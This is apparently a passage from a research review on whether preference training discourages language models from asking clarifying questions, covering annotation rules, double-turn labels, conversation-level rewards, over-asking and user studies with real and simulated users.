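Developers could tell annotators not to mark down clarifying questions, and OpenAI once did so in part. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes a forerunner of ChatGPT, reprints some of the instructions that annotators received. They list examples of helpful behaviour, including asking for clarification when an instruction is "too confusing" and explaining why, and answering the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. An annotator who followed both would reward a clarifying question when a request was garbled. But if the user asked "Is coffee good for you?", the annotator would probably reward an answer that guessed what the user meant, since the question isn't confusing.

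The rules in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which added comparisons to the HelpSteer2 ratings, are harder on clarifying questions. Annotators record a significant preference when one reply is correct, or follows all the instructions, and the other doesn't. If neither reply is correct or follows the instructions, they choose a separate option. Read literally, these rules allow a clarifying question to lose to a direct answer but never to beat one. The question loses if the answer guesses correctly, because it hasn't answered the request. If the guess is wrong, neither reply is correct, so annotators don't pick a winner. When two replies tie on everything else, annotators prefer the shorter one, which would favour a question, but a question and an answer will rarely tie. Annotators may well read the rules more generously.

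Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) rate how strongly they prefer one of two replies and explain their choice in a sentence or two. They also flag prompts that ask for medical, legal or financial advice. A clarifying question is most likely to be worth asking on these prompts, because a wrong guess does the most harm there. If the dataset excludes them, its labels will contain little about clarifying questions in the cases where they matter most.

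Some labels favor a direct answer over a clarifying question because the developer intends them to. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, for example, the question about Rochester loses to a direct answer because OpenAI wants the model to answer, not because a trainer failed to foresee the user's reply. A model that rarely asks questions may therefore be doing what its developer wanted.

### What happened to questions during preference training

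*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's messages with people's in 300 conversations where one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another. At each of that person's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and told it to play the same role. They looked for three "grounding acts": acknowledgements such as "I see", follow-up questions that ask for more, and clarifications that check what somebody meant. GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the people's to contain one.

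That figure is weaker evidence about clarifying questions than it looks. It averages three reductions: 64.3% for follow-ups, 83.4% for acknowledgements and 84.8% for clarifications. People themselves used clarifications in under 4% of their turns in every kind of conversation. The published rates also give a smaller reduction for follow-ups, about 48% on average rather than 64.3%. In the English lessons, the model used follow-ups almost as often as the teachers did, in 11.6% of its turns compared with 12.0% of theirs.

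To investigate what caused the gap between people and GPT-3.5, Shaikh and colleagues trained a model. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on example conversations, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose labels are synthetic. At ten points in each stage, they measured how closely the model matched people in where it used grounding acts.

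Fine-tuning on examples did not consistently change this agreement. During the preference training, agreement fell, and its correlation with the number of training steps was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications. These correlations are strong, but the ten measurements come from successive versions of one model in a single run, so they are much weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would be.

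Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama models that other researchers had trained on labels from real people, using either DPO or PPO, which uses a reward model. The table shows results for the emotional-support conversations, where people used follow-ups in 27.9% of turns and clarifications in 3.1%. An agreement score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model and labels | Follow-ups, before and after | Clarifications, before and after | Agreement on clarifications, before and after |
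|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, synthetic labels, DPO | 20.0%, 16.0% | 0.47%, 0.93% | 0.12, 0.10 |
| Llama, human labels, DPO | 15.2%, 11.2% | 2.24%, 2.11% | 0.14, 0.05 |
| Llama, human labels, PPO | 15.2%, 12.1% | 2.24%, 2.58% | 0.14, 0.07 |

Follow-up questions became 20% to 26% rarer in all three comparisons. The rate of clarifications barely changed in the Llama models and doubled in Mistral, although the percentages suggest that this was an increase from about four messages to eight. So preference training seems to have reduced follow-up questions, with human labels as well as synthetic ones, and to have made the timing of clarifications worse. The hypothesis predicts that clarifications become less frequent, but these results don't clearly show that.

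The labels lean against questions. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair contained a question, that reply was therefore preferred at most 43% of the time. The rate would be lower if any pairs had questions in both replies.

But Shaikh and colleagues counted every question in a reply. A full recipe that ends with "Would you like a vegetarian version?" counts, and so does a question in a story's dialogue. Weaker models may also write more of these questions, and their replies may lose for other reasons. The count doesn't separate replies that asked instead of answering, so it can't show how often those lost.

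### How double-turn labels work

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose judging a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. Their double-turn labels are assigned after the user has replied to the question and seen that answer.

1. They took a question from NQ-Open and the answers that its annotators had given. Each distinct answer stands for one simulated user who wants that answer.
2. One model wrote six candidate clarifying questions, and another wrote a direct answer.
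3. A third model played each user. It knew which answer the user wanted and replied to every clarifying question.
4. A fourth model read the request, the clarifying question and the reply, and answered.
5. Each clarifying question scored the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scored the share it satisfied immediately.
6. The higher score won. If a clarifying question tied with the direct answer, the direct answer won.
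7. The resulting pairs went into DPO training.

When two users ask "Who is the highest paid football player?", one meaning soccer and the other American football, a direct answer about soccer satisfies only the first. Asking which sport they mean can satisfy both, so the clarifying question is the preferred response.

This procedure reveals the outcome of a clarifying question and counts satisfied users instead of votes. The second change may matter as much as the first. In the earlier example, where a request had a 60/40 split between readings, everyone knew how useful the clarifying question was, and the guess still won most comparisons. A developer who showed annotators the whole conversation but then took a majority vote could get the same preference for guessing.

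The tie rule penalizes asking only very slightly, because a clarifying question wins if it satisfies just one more user than the direct answer. If ten users ask for colleges in Rochester and the answer about New York satisfies nine of them, a clarifying question that satisfies all ten would win. The assistant would then learn to ask a question that OpenAI calls a violation. Like F1, the labels also give a rare reading as much weight as a common one.

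A double-turn label depends on the model that answers as well as on the question. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the decision to ask from the answer that follows and finds that the answer is the bottleneck. If a model fails to use a helpful reply from the user, a double-turn label marks the question as worthless. The label correctly records that the user gained nothing from the question, but it discourages a question that would be worth asking once the model had improved. Developers would therefore need to renew the labels as their models change.

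People could supply double-turn labels, but the work would be slow because an annotator would have to write six replies and read seven final answers for each request. Zhang, Knox and Choi used simulated users throughout, so their results don't show what labels real people would give after seeing the whole exchange.

### What the experiments compared

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested several ways of training three small models. The table shows Llama 3's results on AmbigQA. Systems that ask earn credit under F1 only if they also give each answer to the right user. The second column is the average number of messages the assistant needs.

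| System | Messages | F1, unambiguous | F1, ambiguous | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, learned from examples only | 2 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, then single-turn reward model | 2 | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, then double-turn labels | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Chooses, learned from examples only | 1.40 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 28.2 |
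| Chooses, then double-turn labels | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The gap between 30.9 and 36.5 is between two systems that always ask a clarifying question. The single-turn reward model and the double-turn labels were used only to rank these questions against one another, so the result shows that double-turn labels are better for finding useful questions. It doesn't show that single-turn labels teach a model to answer instead of asking, because the comparison included no direct answers.

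The two kinds of label also differed in other ways. The single-turn scores came from Starling, a general reward model trained on preferences between many kinds of replies. The double-turn labels came from factual questions like those in the test, and relied on knowing the right answers. This closer match to the test questions could explain some of the 5.6-point gap. A fairer comparison would have the same people label the same pairs of clarifying questions and direct answers, before and after seeing how the conversation continued, and train a model on each set of labels.

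More than half of the improvement over answering directly came before any preference labels were used. Training on examples of clarifying questions raised the score from 24.8 to 31.5. The single-turn reward model then lowered the score slightly, although it raised scores with the other two base models.

The system that chooses between asking and answering is closer to what a developer would want. Double-turn labels made it ask for clarification on about 57% of the questions instead of 40%, but raised its score by only 0.9 points. It was also poor at recognising ambiguity. In the version built on Llama 2, its decisions matched the human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a system that asked equally often but at random. Always asking would have matched them about 60% of the time, because about 60% of the test questions were ambiguous.

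Zhang, Knox and Choi reply that a clarifying question can be useful even when the request is unambiguous, and may not be useful when it is ambiguous. They trained a separate model to decide when to ask. Its decisions matched the ambiguity labels more often than their own system's did (59.0%), but led to slightly worse answers. Their own system was better than chance at recognising unambiguous questions that it could answer correctly without help (61.9% against 55.4%).

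The training data probably explain this pattern. Only about 10% of the questions in NQ-Open's training set have more than one distinct answer. Each of the others has just one simulated user, so a clarifying question can be preferred only if the direct answer is wrong and the answer after the user's reply is right. Most of the labels therefore teach a model to ask when it would otherwise get the answer wrong, which is often because it doesn't know the facts. These labels can't teach it to recognize when a question has two readings.

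### Whether the simulated user gives away the answer

In these experiments, asking users what they meant helped about as much on unambiguous questions as on ambiguous ones, even though it shouldn't help much when a request has only one meaning. The table shows how many F1 points the system that always asks and was trained on double-turn labels gained over direct answers for each base model.

| Base model | Gain on unambiguous questions | Gain on ambiguous questions |
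|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.9 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Gemma | 14.6 | 11.8 |

One likely reason is that the simulated user knows the answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi discarded replies that contained it word for word, but hints could still get through. In one of their examples, the user asks when the *Sea of Monsters* film was released. The model asks whether the user means the 2013 film or the 2022 one, and the user chooses 2013. The model then gives the correct date in August 2013, while the system that answers directly gave March 2010. A real user who wanted to know when the film came out couldn't have supplied the year.

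In another example, a user asks, "Who won the nobel prize for peace in 2014?" The model asks which individual or organisation won it, which just repeats the user's question. The user replies, "The individuals who won." The plural shows there was more than one winner, and the model names both Kailash Satyarthi and Malala Yousafzai instead of Satyarthi alone.

Hints may not explain the whole gain. Annotators may have missed a second reading of some questions they marked as unambiguous, and a separately trained model gives the answers after a clarifying question. Still, a gain this large on questions that supposedly needed no clarification makes the gain on ambiguous questions hard to interpret.

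Later work has a similar problem. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, trained a small reasoning model to ask a simulated user questions while it works on a problem. They also tested it on TriviaQA, whose quiz questions mostly need no clarification. The model got 20% right with no user to question, 26% when a small Llama model played the user and 46% when GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini can answer 81% of these questions itself. Since the quiz questions stayed the same and only the user's knowledge changed, the model was probably getting help with the facts. Chen and colleagues instead take the improvement as a sign that the model detects gaps in its information and uses feedback to fill them.

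A better simulated user would be given what the person meant but not the answer. Li and colleagues come closer to this by giving theirs the intended version of the question, but they also give it the document that contains the answer.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Other researchers have dropped the single-turn label in favour of a reward for how the whole conversation turns out. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, have a language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reply's reward is the average value of those continuations:

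reward = success at the task − penalty for length + interactivity

A judge model scores interactivity, and the length penalty applies to the text the user reads and writes. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on writing, coding and mathematics.

One of their cases shows the single-turn problem. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words, but doesn't say how to treat punctuation or common words. One reply is complete code that removes both, and the other is a question about what the user needs. A judge model that scored only the next message for helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on a measure of immediate success, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward included the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate their method, but it is close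 to what the hypothesis describes.

However, rewarding whole conversations doesn't reliably make models ask. Li and colleagues trained a model called CIGAsk on questions about financial tables. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it never asked a clarifying question, so a model can stop asking without any preference labels. When they then rewarded only the accuracy of its final answer, it asked for clarification on only 8.7% of the ambiguous questions. A reward can reinforce only what a model tries, and a model that starts out not asking has few good questions to learn from.

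Li and colleagues solved this with two additions. A bonus of 0.3 rewards asking at least once about an ambiguous question, and the model loses 0.3 for failing to do so or for asking about a clear one. The other addition scores the user's reply. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without that reply:

information gain = log P(correct answer | reply) − log P(correct answer | no reply)

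With both additions, the model asked clarifying questions for 87.3% of the ambiguous questions, and the F1 of its final answers rose from 0.683 to 0.795. Most of the asking depended on the bonus, since removing it cut the rate to 17.1%. But the bonus requires labels marking which questions are ambiguous, so the model learned when to ask from annotators' judgements of ambiguity as well as from how conversations ended.

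Zhang and colleagues, who built VagueBench, use another method, DialogGRPO. Before training, they map out possible conversations for each query. At each point, a strong language model that can see the hidden details proposes several questions, and a simulated user replies. They merge paths that recover the same details, which keeps the map small. A question's reward combines a score for the details it recovers immediately with the average quality of the final answers it could lead to, minus a penalty for length. The trained model never sees the hidden details. It learns to prefer questions with higher rewards than the alternatives at the same point.

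The look-ahead part of the reward improved the final answers. Without it, their coverage of what the user wanted fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on fully vague queries, while the number of details recovered per question barely changed. But imitation produced most of the increase in asking, without any comparison of rewards. A model that only imitated the best conversations on the map asked clarifying questions on 85.6% of the fully vague queries, compared with 91.2% for DialogGRPO and 2.0% for the untrained model.

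CollabLLM's training had a much smaller effect on the same test. Zhang and colleagues ran the published model on VagueBench, where it asked clarifying questions on 4.4% of the fully vague queries, up from 1.2% before training. DialogGRPO reached 82.0% from the same starting model. The comparison favours DialogGRPO because Wu and colleagues hadn't trained CollabLLM on queries like these, but it suggests that what a model learns from whole conversations about code and documents may not carry over to everyday requests.

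### Whether these methods cause over-asking

A model can ask about more ambiguous requests because it has become better at recognising them or because it has become readier to ask about anything. Psychologists separate these with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of ambiguous requests it asks about) − z(share of clear requests it asks about)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A model that asks about both kinds at the same rate scores 0, whatever that rate is. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates. Abg-CoQA contains questions about short passages, and PACIFIC contains Li and colleagues' financial questions.

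| Model | Test | Asks when ambiguous or vague | Asks when clear | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Abg-CoQA | 15.4% | 4.4% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abg-CoQA | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.3 |
| CollabLLM | Abg-CoQA | 52.8% | 27.7% | 0.7 |
| *Reasoning While Asking* | Abg-CoQA | 49.5% | 29.5% | 0.5 |
| CIGAsk, final answer only | PACIFIC | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.5 |
| CIGAsk, full method | PACIFIC | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.8 |
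| DialogGRPO (Qwen) | VagueBench, fully vague | 91.2% | 5.2% | 3.0 |
| DialogGRPO (Qwen) | AmbigQA | 16.3% | about 10% | 0.3 |

Three of the methods led models to ask clarifying questions about more than a quarter of clear requests. CollabLLM distinguishes ambiguous requests from clear ones better than the Llama model it started from, but no better than GPT-4o, which asks far less often. CIGAsk improved a great deal on its own kind of data, but only 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so about six in ten of CIGAsk's clarifying questions still went to requests that didn't need one.

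The rewards explain some of this. The formula used by Chen and colleagues gives a model more for asking, although they say it leads a model to answer clear requests directly. A correct answer earns 1 point if the model asked nothing. If it asked, it also earns a bonus equal to the helpfulness of its questions, rated from 0 to 1, multiplied by an efficiency factor that shrinks with every question after the first. With helpfulness at 0.5 and a limit of five questions, a correct answer earns 1.5 points after one question and 1.25 after three. A correct answer therefore scores higher after three questions than after none, unless the judge model gives needless questions a helpfulness of zero. When the researchers removed the efficiency factor, the average conversation grew from 1.8 turns to 2.6.

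CIGAsk has a milder version of the same problem. The model loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, but the information gain from the reply can add as much as 0.6 before the training procedure rescales the rewards. Without the information gain, the model asked for clarification on 16.7% of clear questions instead of 26.0%, and on 76.3% of ambiguous ones instead of 87.3%. Zhao and colleagues also build the thoroughness that AskBench rewards into their example conversations, in which the assistant answers only after a "strict coverage checker" has found a value for every missing item.

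DialogGRPO seems to avoid over-asking, since it asks clarifying questions on 5.2% of complete queries. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the comparison between candidate questions, which they say suppresses asking when none of them would gain much. Their formula doesn't obviously do this. It weights each question in training by exp(A/β), where A is the question's advantage over the alternatives and β is a constant. If all the candidates are equally useless, A is 0 and the weight is 1 for each, so training still makes them more likely. The low rate more likely comes from the example conversations, which stop when a language model judges that the assistant knows enough. The model trained only to imitate the best conversations asked almost as rarely, on 6.4% of complete queries.

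The low rate is also partly due to VagueBench's easy complete queries. On AmbigQA the same model's d′ is only 0.3, and it asks about few clear questions mainly because it asks about few questions overall. Outside its training data, CIGAsk also rarely asks. It asked about 9.4% of a sample from NQ-Open, far below the share that AmbigQA's annotators marked as ambiguous. Both models still mostly answer directly on short factual questions unlike those they trained on.

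## Whether people are better served when they are asked

Most of the training methods described so far used simulated users, so their results can't show whether real people benefit from clarifying questions. Studies with real people measure at least four outcomes: how satisfied they are, how well the answer fits what they wanted, how much effort the conversation takes, and whether they catch the remaining mistakes. A question can improve one outcome and worsen another, so a single overall rating can be misleading.

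### An experiment with planted mistakes

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 people to make everyday decisions with an AI assistant. Each person worked through three of six scenarios: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a night in New York, renting an apartment, buying a car, and arranging a group dinner. Every scenario had three parts, and each part set a firm requirement but left a preference open. In the smart lock scenario, for example, participants had to have the lock installed within a week but could choose to install it themselves or pay a fitter. The assistant asked half the participants about two of the three preferences before making a recommendation, and gave the other half a recommendation immediately.

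Each participant saw three recommendations that the researchers had prepared in advance. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. A faulty recommendation might describe a lock that someone could fit themselves, as they wanted, but with a mounting bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault by comparing them with the recommendation.

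| Measure | No questions | Two questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.043 |
| "Understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.020 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.009 |
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s | 0.003 |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% | 0.024 |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
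| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Named the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |
| Opened a source | 46% | 37% | 0.22 |
| Usefulness of the recommendation (1–7) | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.15 |
| Mental demand of evaluating it (1–7) | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.53 |

The last five differences are not statistically significant, and neither are the differences in trust. The study therefore shows that people who had answered questions accepted more faulty recommendations, but it does not establish that they noticed fewer faults. They did notice fewer in this sample, and Zheng and colleagues think a larger sample is needed to measure an effect of that size.

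Whether people notice a fault and whether they accept the recommendation can differ, because people also reject recommendations that don't suit them. Where the assistant hadn't asked about a preference, the researchers chose one at random. Recommendations therefore matched an average of 1.5 of a participant's three preferences without questions and 2.5 with them. Participants who had answered questions asked for changes on grounds of taste to 11% of recommendations, compared with 19% for those who hadn't been asked any. Some people in the latter group probably rejected a faulty recommendation for reasons unrelated to the fault.

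With questions, participants accepted both correct and faulty recommendations more often, but they don't seem to have become worse at telling the two apart. They accepted correct recommendations 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with questions.

The exception was faults in the parts the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in those parts, compared with 43% when the fault was in the part it hadn't asked about. They also named the fault less often (23% against 37%). Both differences were significant. The group that answered no questions accepted 39% and named the fault in 38%, which is close to the figures for the part the assistant hadn't asked about. So nearly all the extra risk was in the parts the questions covered.

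Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. One, based on conversational grounding, is that answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled. The other is that people may read a paragraph less critically when it follows their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the assistant always used people's replies. Adding a third group, whose recommendations matched their preferences without any questions, could help. If those people also checked less, an assistant that remembers its users would carry the same risk as one that asks.

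It is also unclear whether the questions saved effort. Participants who answered them spent about 46 seconds less reviewing each recommendation and filling in the evaluation page, but that excludes the time they spent answering. Few thought answering was much extra work. However, the researchers had screened the questions for relevance and offered two ready-made replies to each, so questions an assistant writes itself may take more effort to answer.

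Whether it is good for people to accept recommendations more readily depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two thirds of the recommendations in the experiment were faulty, far more than most people would tolerate. If one in ten were faulty and people accepted recommendations at the same rates as in the study, the questions would lead them to accept about 13 more correct recommendations without changes, and about one more faulty one, for every 100 they received. That would be fine for earbuds but might not be for medication. People may also check even less when mistakes are rare.

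### What a rating after the conversation can show

Participants in this study rated their satisfaction before the researchers told them about the planted faults. Those who had answered questions were more satisfied, even though their recommendations contained just as many faults and they had accepted more of them. Graders would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the questions helped depending on whether they used the ratings or counted accepted faults, so a rating given after the conversation can't settle which response was better.

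This is a problem for double-turn labels if people supply them, because an annotator who has just replied to a question may check the resulting answer less carefully. A developer could have someone outside the conversation compare the answer with the stated requirements. Recording satisfaction and correctness separately would also help. Zhang, Knox and Choi avoided the problem by comparing each answer with a known correct one, which isn't possible for most everyday requests.

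The experiment gives little reason to stop asking questions, though. The researchers planted the same number of faults in both groups' recommendations, so the questions could not prevent any. A real assistant might make fewer mistakes once it knew more about the user. Measuring that requires studies in which the assistant writes its own answers.

### Whether people prefer the answers

Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, tested whether asking users questions first improves letters, emails and short reports. A model asked each user three questions and then wrote two versions of the document, one using the replies and one using only the original request. The study covered 71 documents from 65 people, whose requests ranged from a letter to the parents of a school robotics club to a divorce letter for a cat.

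Users preferred the version based on their replies in 41 cases and the other version in 25, with no preference in five. The published p-value is 0.028, but it appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.07, so the result is only suggestive.

Two features of the design also favoured the questions. The model's instructions asked for "creative original insights" only in the version that used the replies, so some of the preference may be for livelier writing. Users abandoned 14 of the 89 requests before finishing, and people who disliked the questions were probably more likely to leave. Among those who stayed, 59% disagreed that the questions were annoying, and 74% agreed that answering had made them think about their request in new ways, which a direct answer with a stated assumption might not do.

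Users could then revise either version up to three times, and did so in 36 cases. After revision, 18 preferred the version based on their replies and 13 the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. When Tix asked which version would be more useful, the count was 13 to 12. The numbers are too small to show that the two versions ended up equally good, but they fit the argument that a poor first guess is easy to correct, at least in a one-page document. However, some users found revising frustrating and said the version based on their replies was a better starting point.

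In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google studied people with real questions about their own health. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask for context and compared it with the ordinary model. In the main study, 130 people in the US used both models in random order. The trained version asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary model.

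In a direct comparison, participants thought the version that asked more questions was more helpful, asked more relevant questions, was better tailored to their situation and understood their goals better. But they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or progress towards their goal, or on which assistant they would choose next time.

The trained version showed its best answer so far in a column next to its questions, so nobody had to wait for information, and the study therefore didn't test asking instead of answering. The ordinary model used a single column, and Sayres and colleagues accept that the layout may have contributed to the result. They also didn't measure whether the answers were medically correct. Given the experiment with planted mistakes, it would be unwise to assume that an answer that feels more personal is more accurate.

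In a small interview study, the researchers compared an assistant that asked questions for several turns before answering with one that answered immediately and then asked. Eight of the ten participants, all of whom had unexplained symptoms, preferred the assistant that asked first. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor. The benefit may be specific to symptoms, where people often don't know which details matter. In the main study, conversations about symptoms were longer with the version that asked more (5.0 turns compared with 3.3), while other conversations did not differ significantly in length.

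In another interview study, the assistant gave long answers with clarifying questions at the end or in the middle, and only one of ten participants replied to the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". A reply that combines an answer with a question may therefore seem ideal to a grader who reads every word but be no more useful than a plain answer to a user who skims.

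### Good and bad questions in search

Search studies suggest that the quality of a question matters greatly. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues observed 89 people in 241 web searches. Experts wrote questions at three levels of quality, and test users confirmed the labels. For someone planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" A poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

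| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1–5) | Session time | Relevant results found | Found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 s | 1.86 | 1.7 |
| Poor ones only | 3.00 | 69 s | 2.17 | 1.9 |
| Middling ones only | 3.63 | 56 s | 1.58 | 1.7 |
| Good ones only | 3.65 | 90 s | 2.96 | 2.0 |
| One at every search, including good ones | 3.32 | 109 s | 2.47 | 1.4 |

People who saw only good questions were more satisfied and found more relevant results than those who saw no questions, but they spent longer searching. Those who saw a question at every search were no more satisfied than people who saw none, and they found fewer results per minute. These findings support asking selectively, but the figures are rough because the study used only four search tasks and individual results varied widely. The differences in search time and relevant results from the group without questions were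 not statistically significant.

Satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of the answer. People who saw only poor questions were the least satisfied, yet they found slightly more per minute than people who saw none, though that difference may be due to chance. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a survey chapter, cites a voice search study with the opposite pattern, in which clarification improved people's experience even when it didn't improve the system's performance.

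*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) reports a large user study in which good questions improved both search performance and satisfaction. Middling and poor questions did harm, and people may have been better off without them. The evidence on middling questions is mixed, since the table above suggests they are harmless or even welcome. In both studies, good questions helped and poor ones annoyed people. An assistant that can't tell in advance whether its question is good should therefore be more reluctant to ask it.

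### Whether simulated users can stand in for people

Studies with real people are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks rely on simulated users, who usually know exactly what they want, reply truthfully and never leave. In *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), for example, the simulated user is a "cooperative search user" that answers from a description of the hidden need. The one in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) is even more helpful. It answers any question with exactly the information that the researchers removed from the task, so a useless question gets the same information as a perfect one.

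*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) tested all three assumptions with real people. Participants read a description of a product and then helped a shopping system find it by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions about its features. One group of 53 used a system that proceeded as if they had answered every question correctly. Another group of 48 used a system that relied on the answers they actually gave.

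| | System corrects wrong answers | System uses answers as given |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 17% | 12% |
| "Not sure" | 10% | 10% |
| Questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

The first column is close to what a benchmark with a truthful simulated user would measure. In the second, people's mistakes misled the system, so they had to answer almost twice as many questions and were much more likely to give up. A typical answer took about five seconds, and 98% of the first group called the questions easy, so they don't seem to have made errors because they found the questions hard.

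Mistakes like these can change whether asking is worthwhile. In the earlier example of an assistant that is 80% sure what a user means, asking scored 0.90 and guessing 0.80, assuming users reply correctly. If 12% to 17% of replies are wrong and each leads to a wrong answer, asking scores only 0.73 to 0.78, so the assistant should guess. The error rate is probably lower when people describe their own wishes than when they describe a product they have just read about, and most of the errors came from a few questions. Still, a benchmark that assumes no errors will tend to favour asking.

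Real people also ignore some questions. In the web-search study by Zou, Sun and colleagues, searchers clicked an answer to 63% of the good questions they saw and 26% of the poor ones. Simulated users reply every time, so testing with them doesn't show which questions people would skip.

Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated customers with real people on clarification. Their measure covers how users seek information and express uncertainty, and a score of 100 means that a simulator matches people exactly. Separate groups of people scored 88 when compared with one another. Among the 16 simulators in the main results, GPT-5-mini came closest with 83, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60 and one model built to imitate people scored 39. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The measure doesn't show whether a simulator's replies to an assistant's questions are as error-prone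 as a person's. The human participants worked from written instructions describing what the customer wanted, so people with half-formed wishes of their own might differ even more from the simulators.

The simulated customers made the assistant look more successful than it was with people. Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated users overestimated an assistant's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones, so evaluators can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount. Changing the model that played the user moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points, more than many of the differences that benchmarks report between assistants.

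The coding benchmark *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) gives its simulated users different personas based on records of real conversations, because people differ in how they express, disclose and revise what they need. Two annotators checked whether the personas behaved distinctly, but distinct personas may still be unlike real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their behaviour and people's. Combining pairs of simulators with different strengths was a first step towards closing it.

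Unrealistic users can also bias a test towards guessing. When they can correct a wrong guess, as in the test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, they notice nearly every one. In the experiment with planted mistakes, of the people who answered no questions, only half later said they had noticed the fault, even though the requirement it broke was on the screen. Those faults were not wrong guesses about what someone meant, so the figure is only a rough guide. But if people missed half of wrong guesses, the earlier formula would slightly favour asking when an assistant was 80% sure, even if a mistake did no further harm.

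## Whether long tasks change the balance

Most of the evidence so far comes from conversations in which the assistant replies within seconds. Developers also use assistants as agents that take dozens or hundreds of steps on their own, such as searching files, running code and filling in forms. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building the wrong table for a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters. A question at the second step could have prevented the mistake.

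A wrong guess does more harm in a long task because more work depends on it. A question can also cause a longer delay if the agent has to wait for a user who has gone to do something else. But the agent can look up some of what the user left out, so it may need fewer questions. Researchers can often test the finished work, for instance by running the code, instead of asking a grader which reply looks better. Such a test still depends on one reading of the request, which the agent has to guess or ask about.

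### How fast an answer loses its value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how much delay hurts performance, using 84 tasks that Pu, Lee and colleagues had made incomplete for their benchmark, *LHAW* (2026). The agents couldn't ask questions. Partway through each task, a user message supplied the missing detail in an offhand remark, for example that the file should be CSV rather than JSON. The researchers set the timing of the message as a percentage of the number of actions the agent needed when it had complete instructions.

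The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. A request with a missing goal doesn't specify what to produce, and one with a missing input doesn't specify which file or data source to use. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software.

| Missing detail | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
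|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

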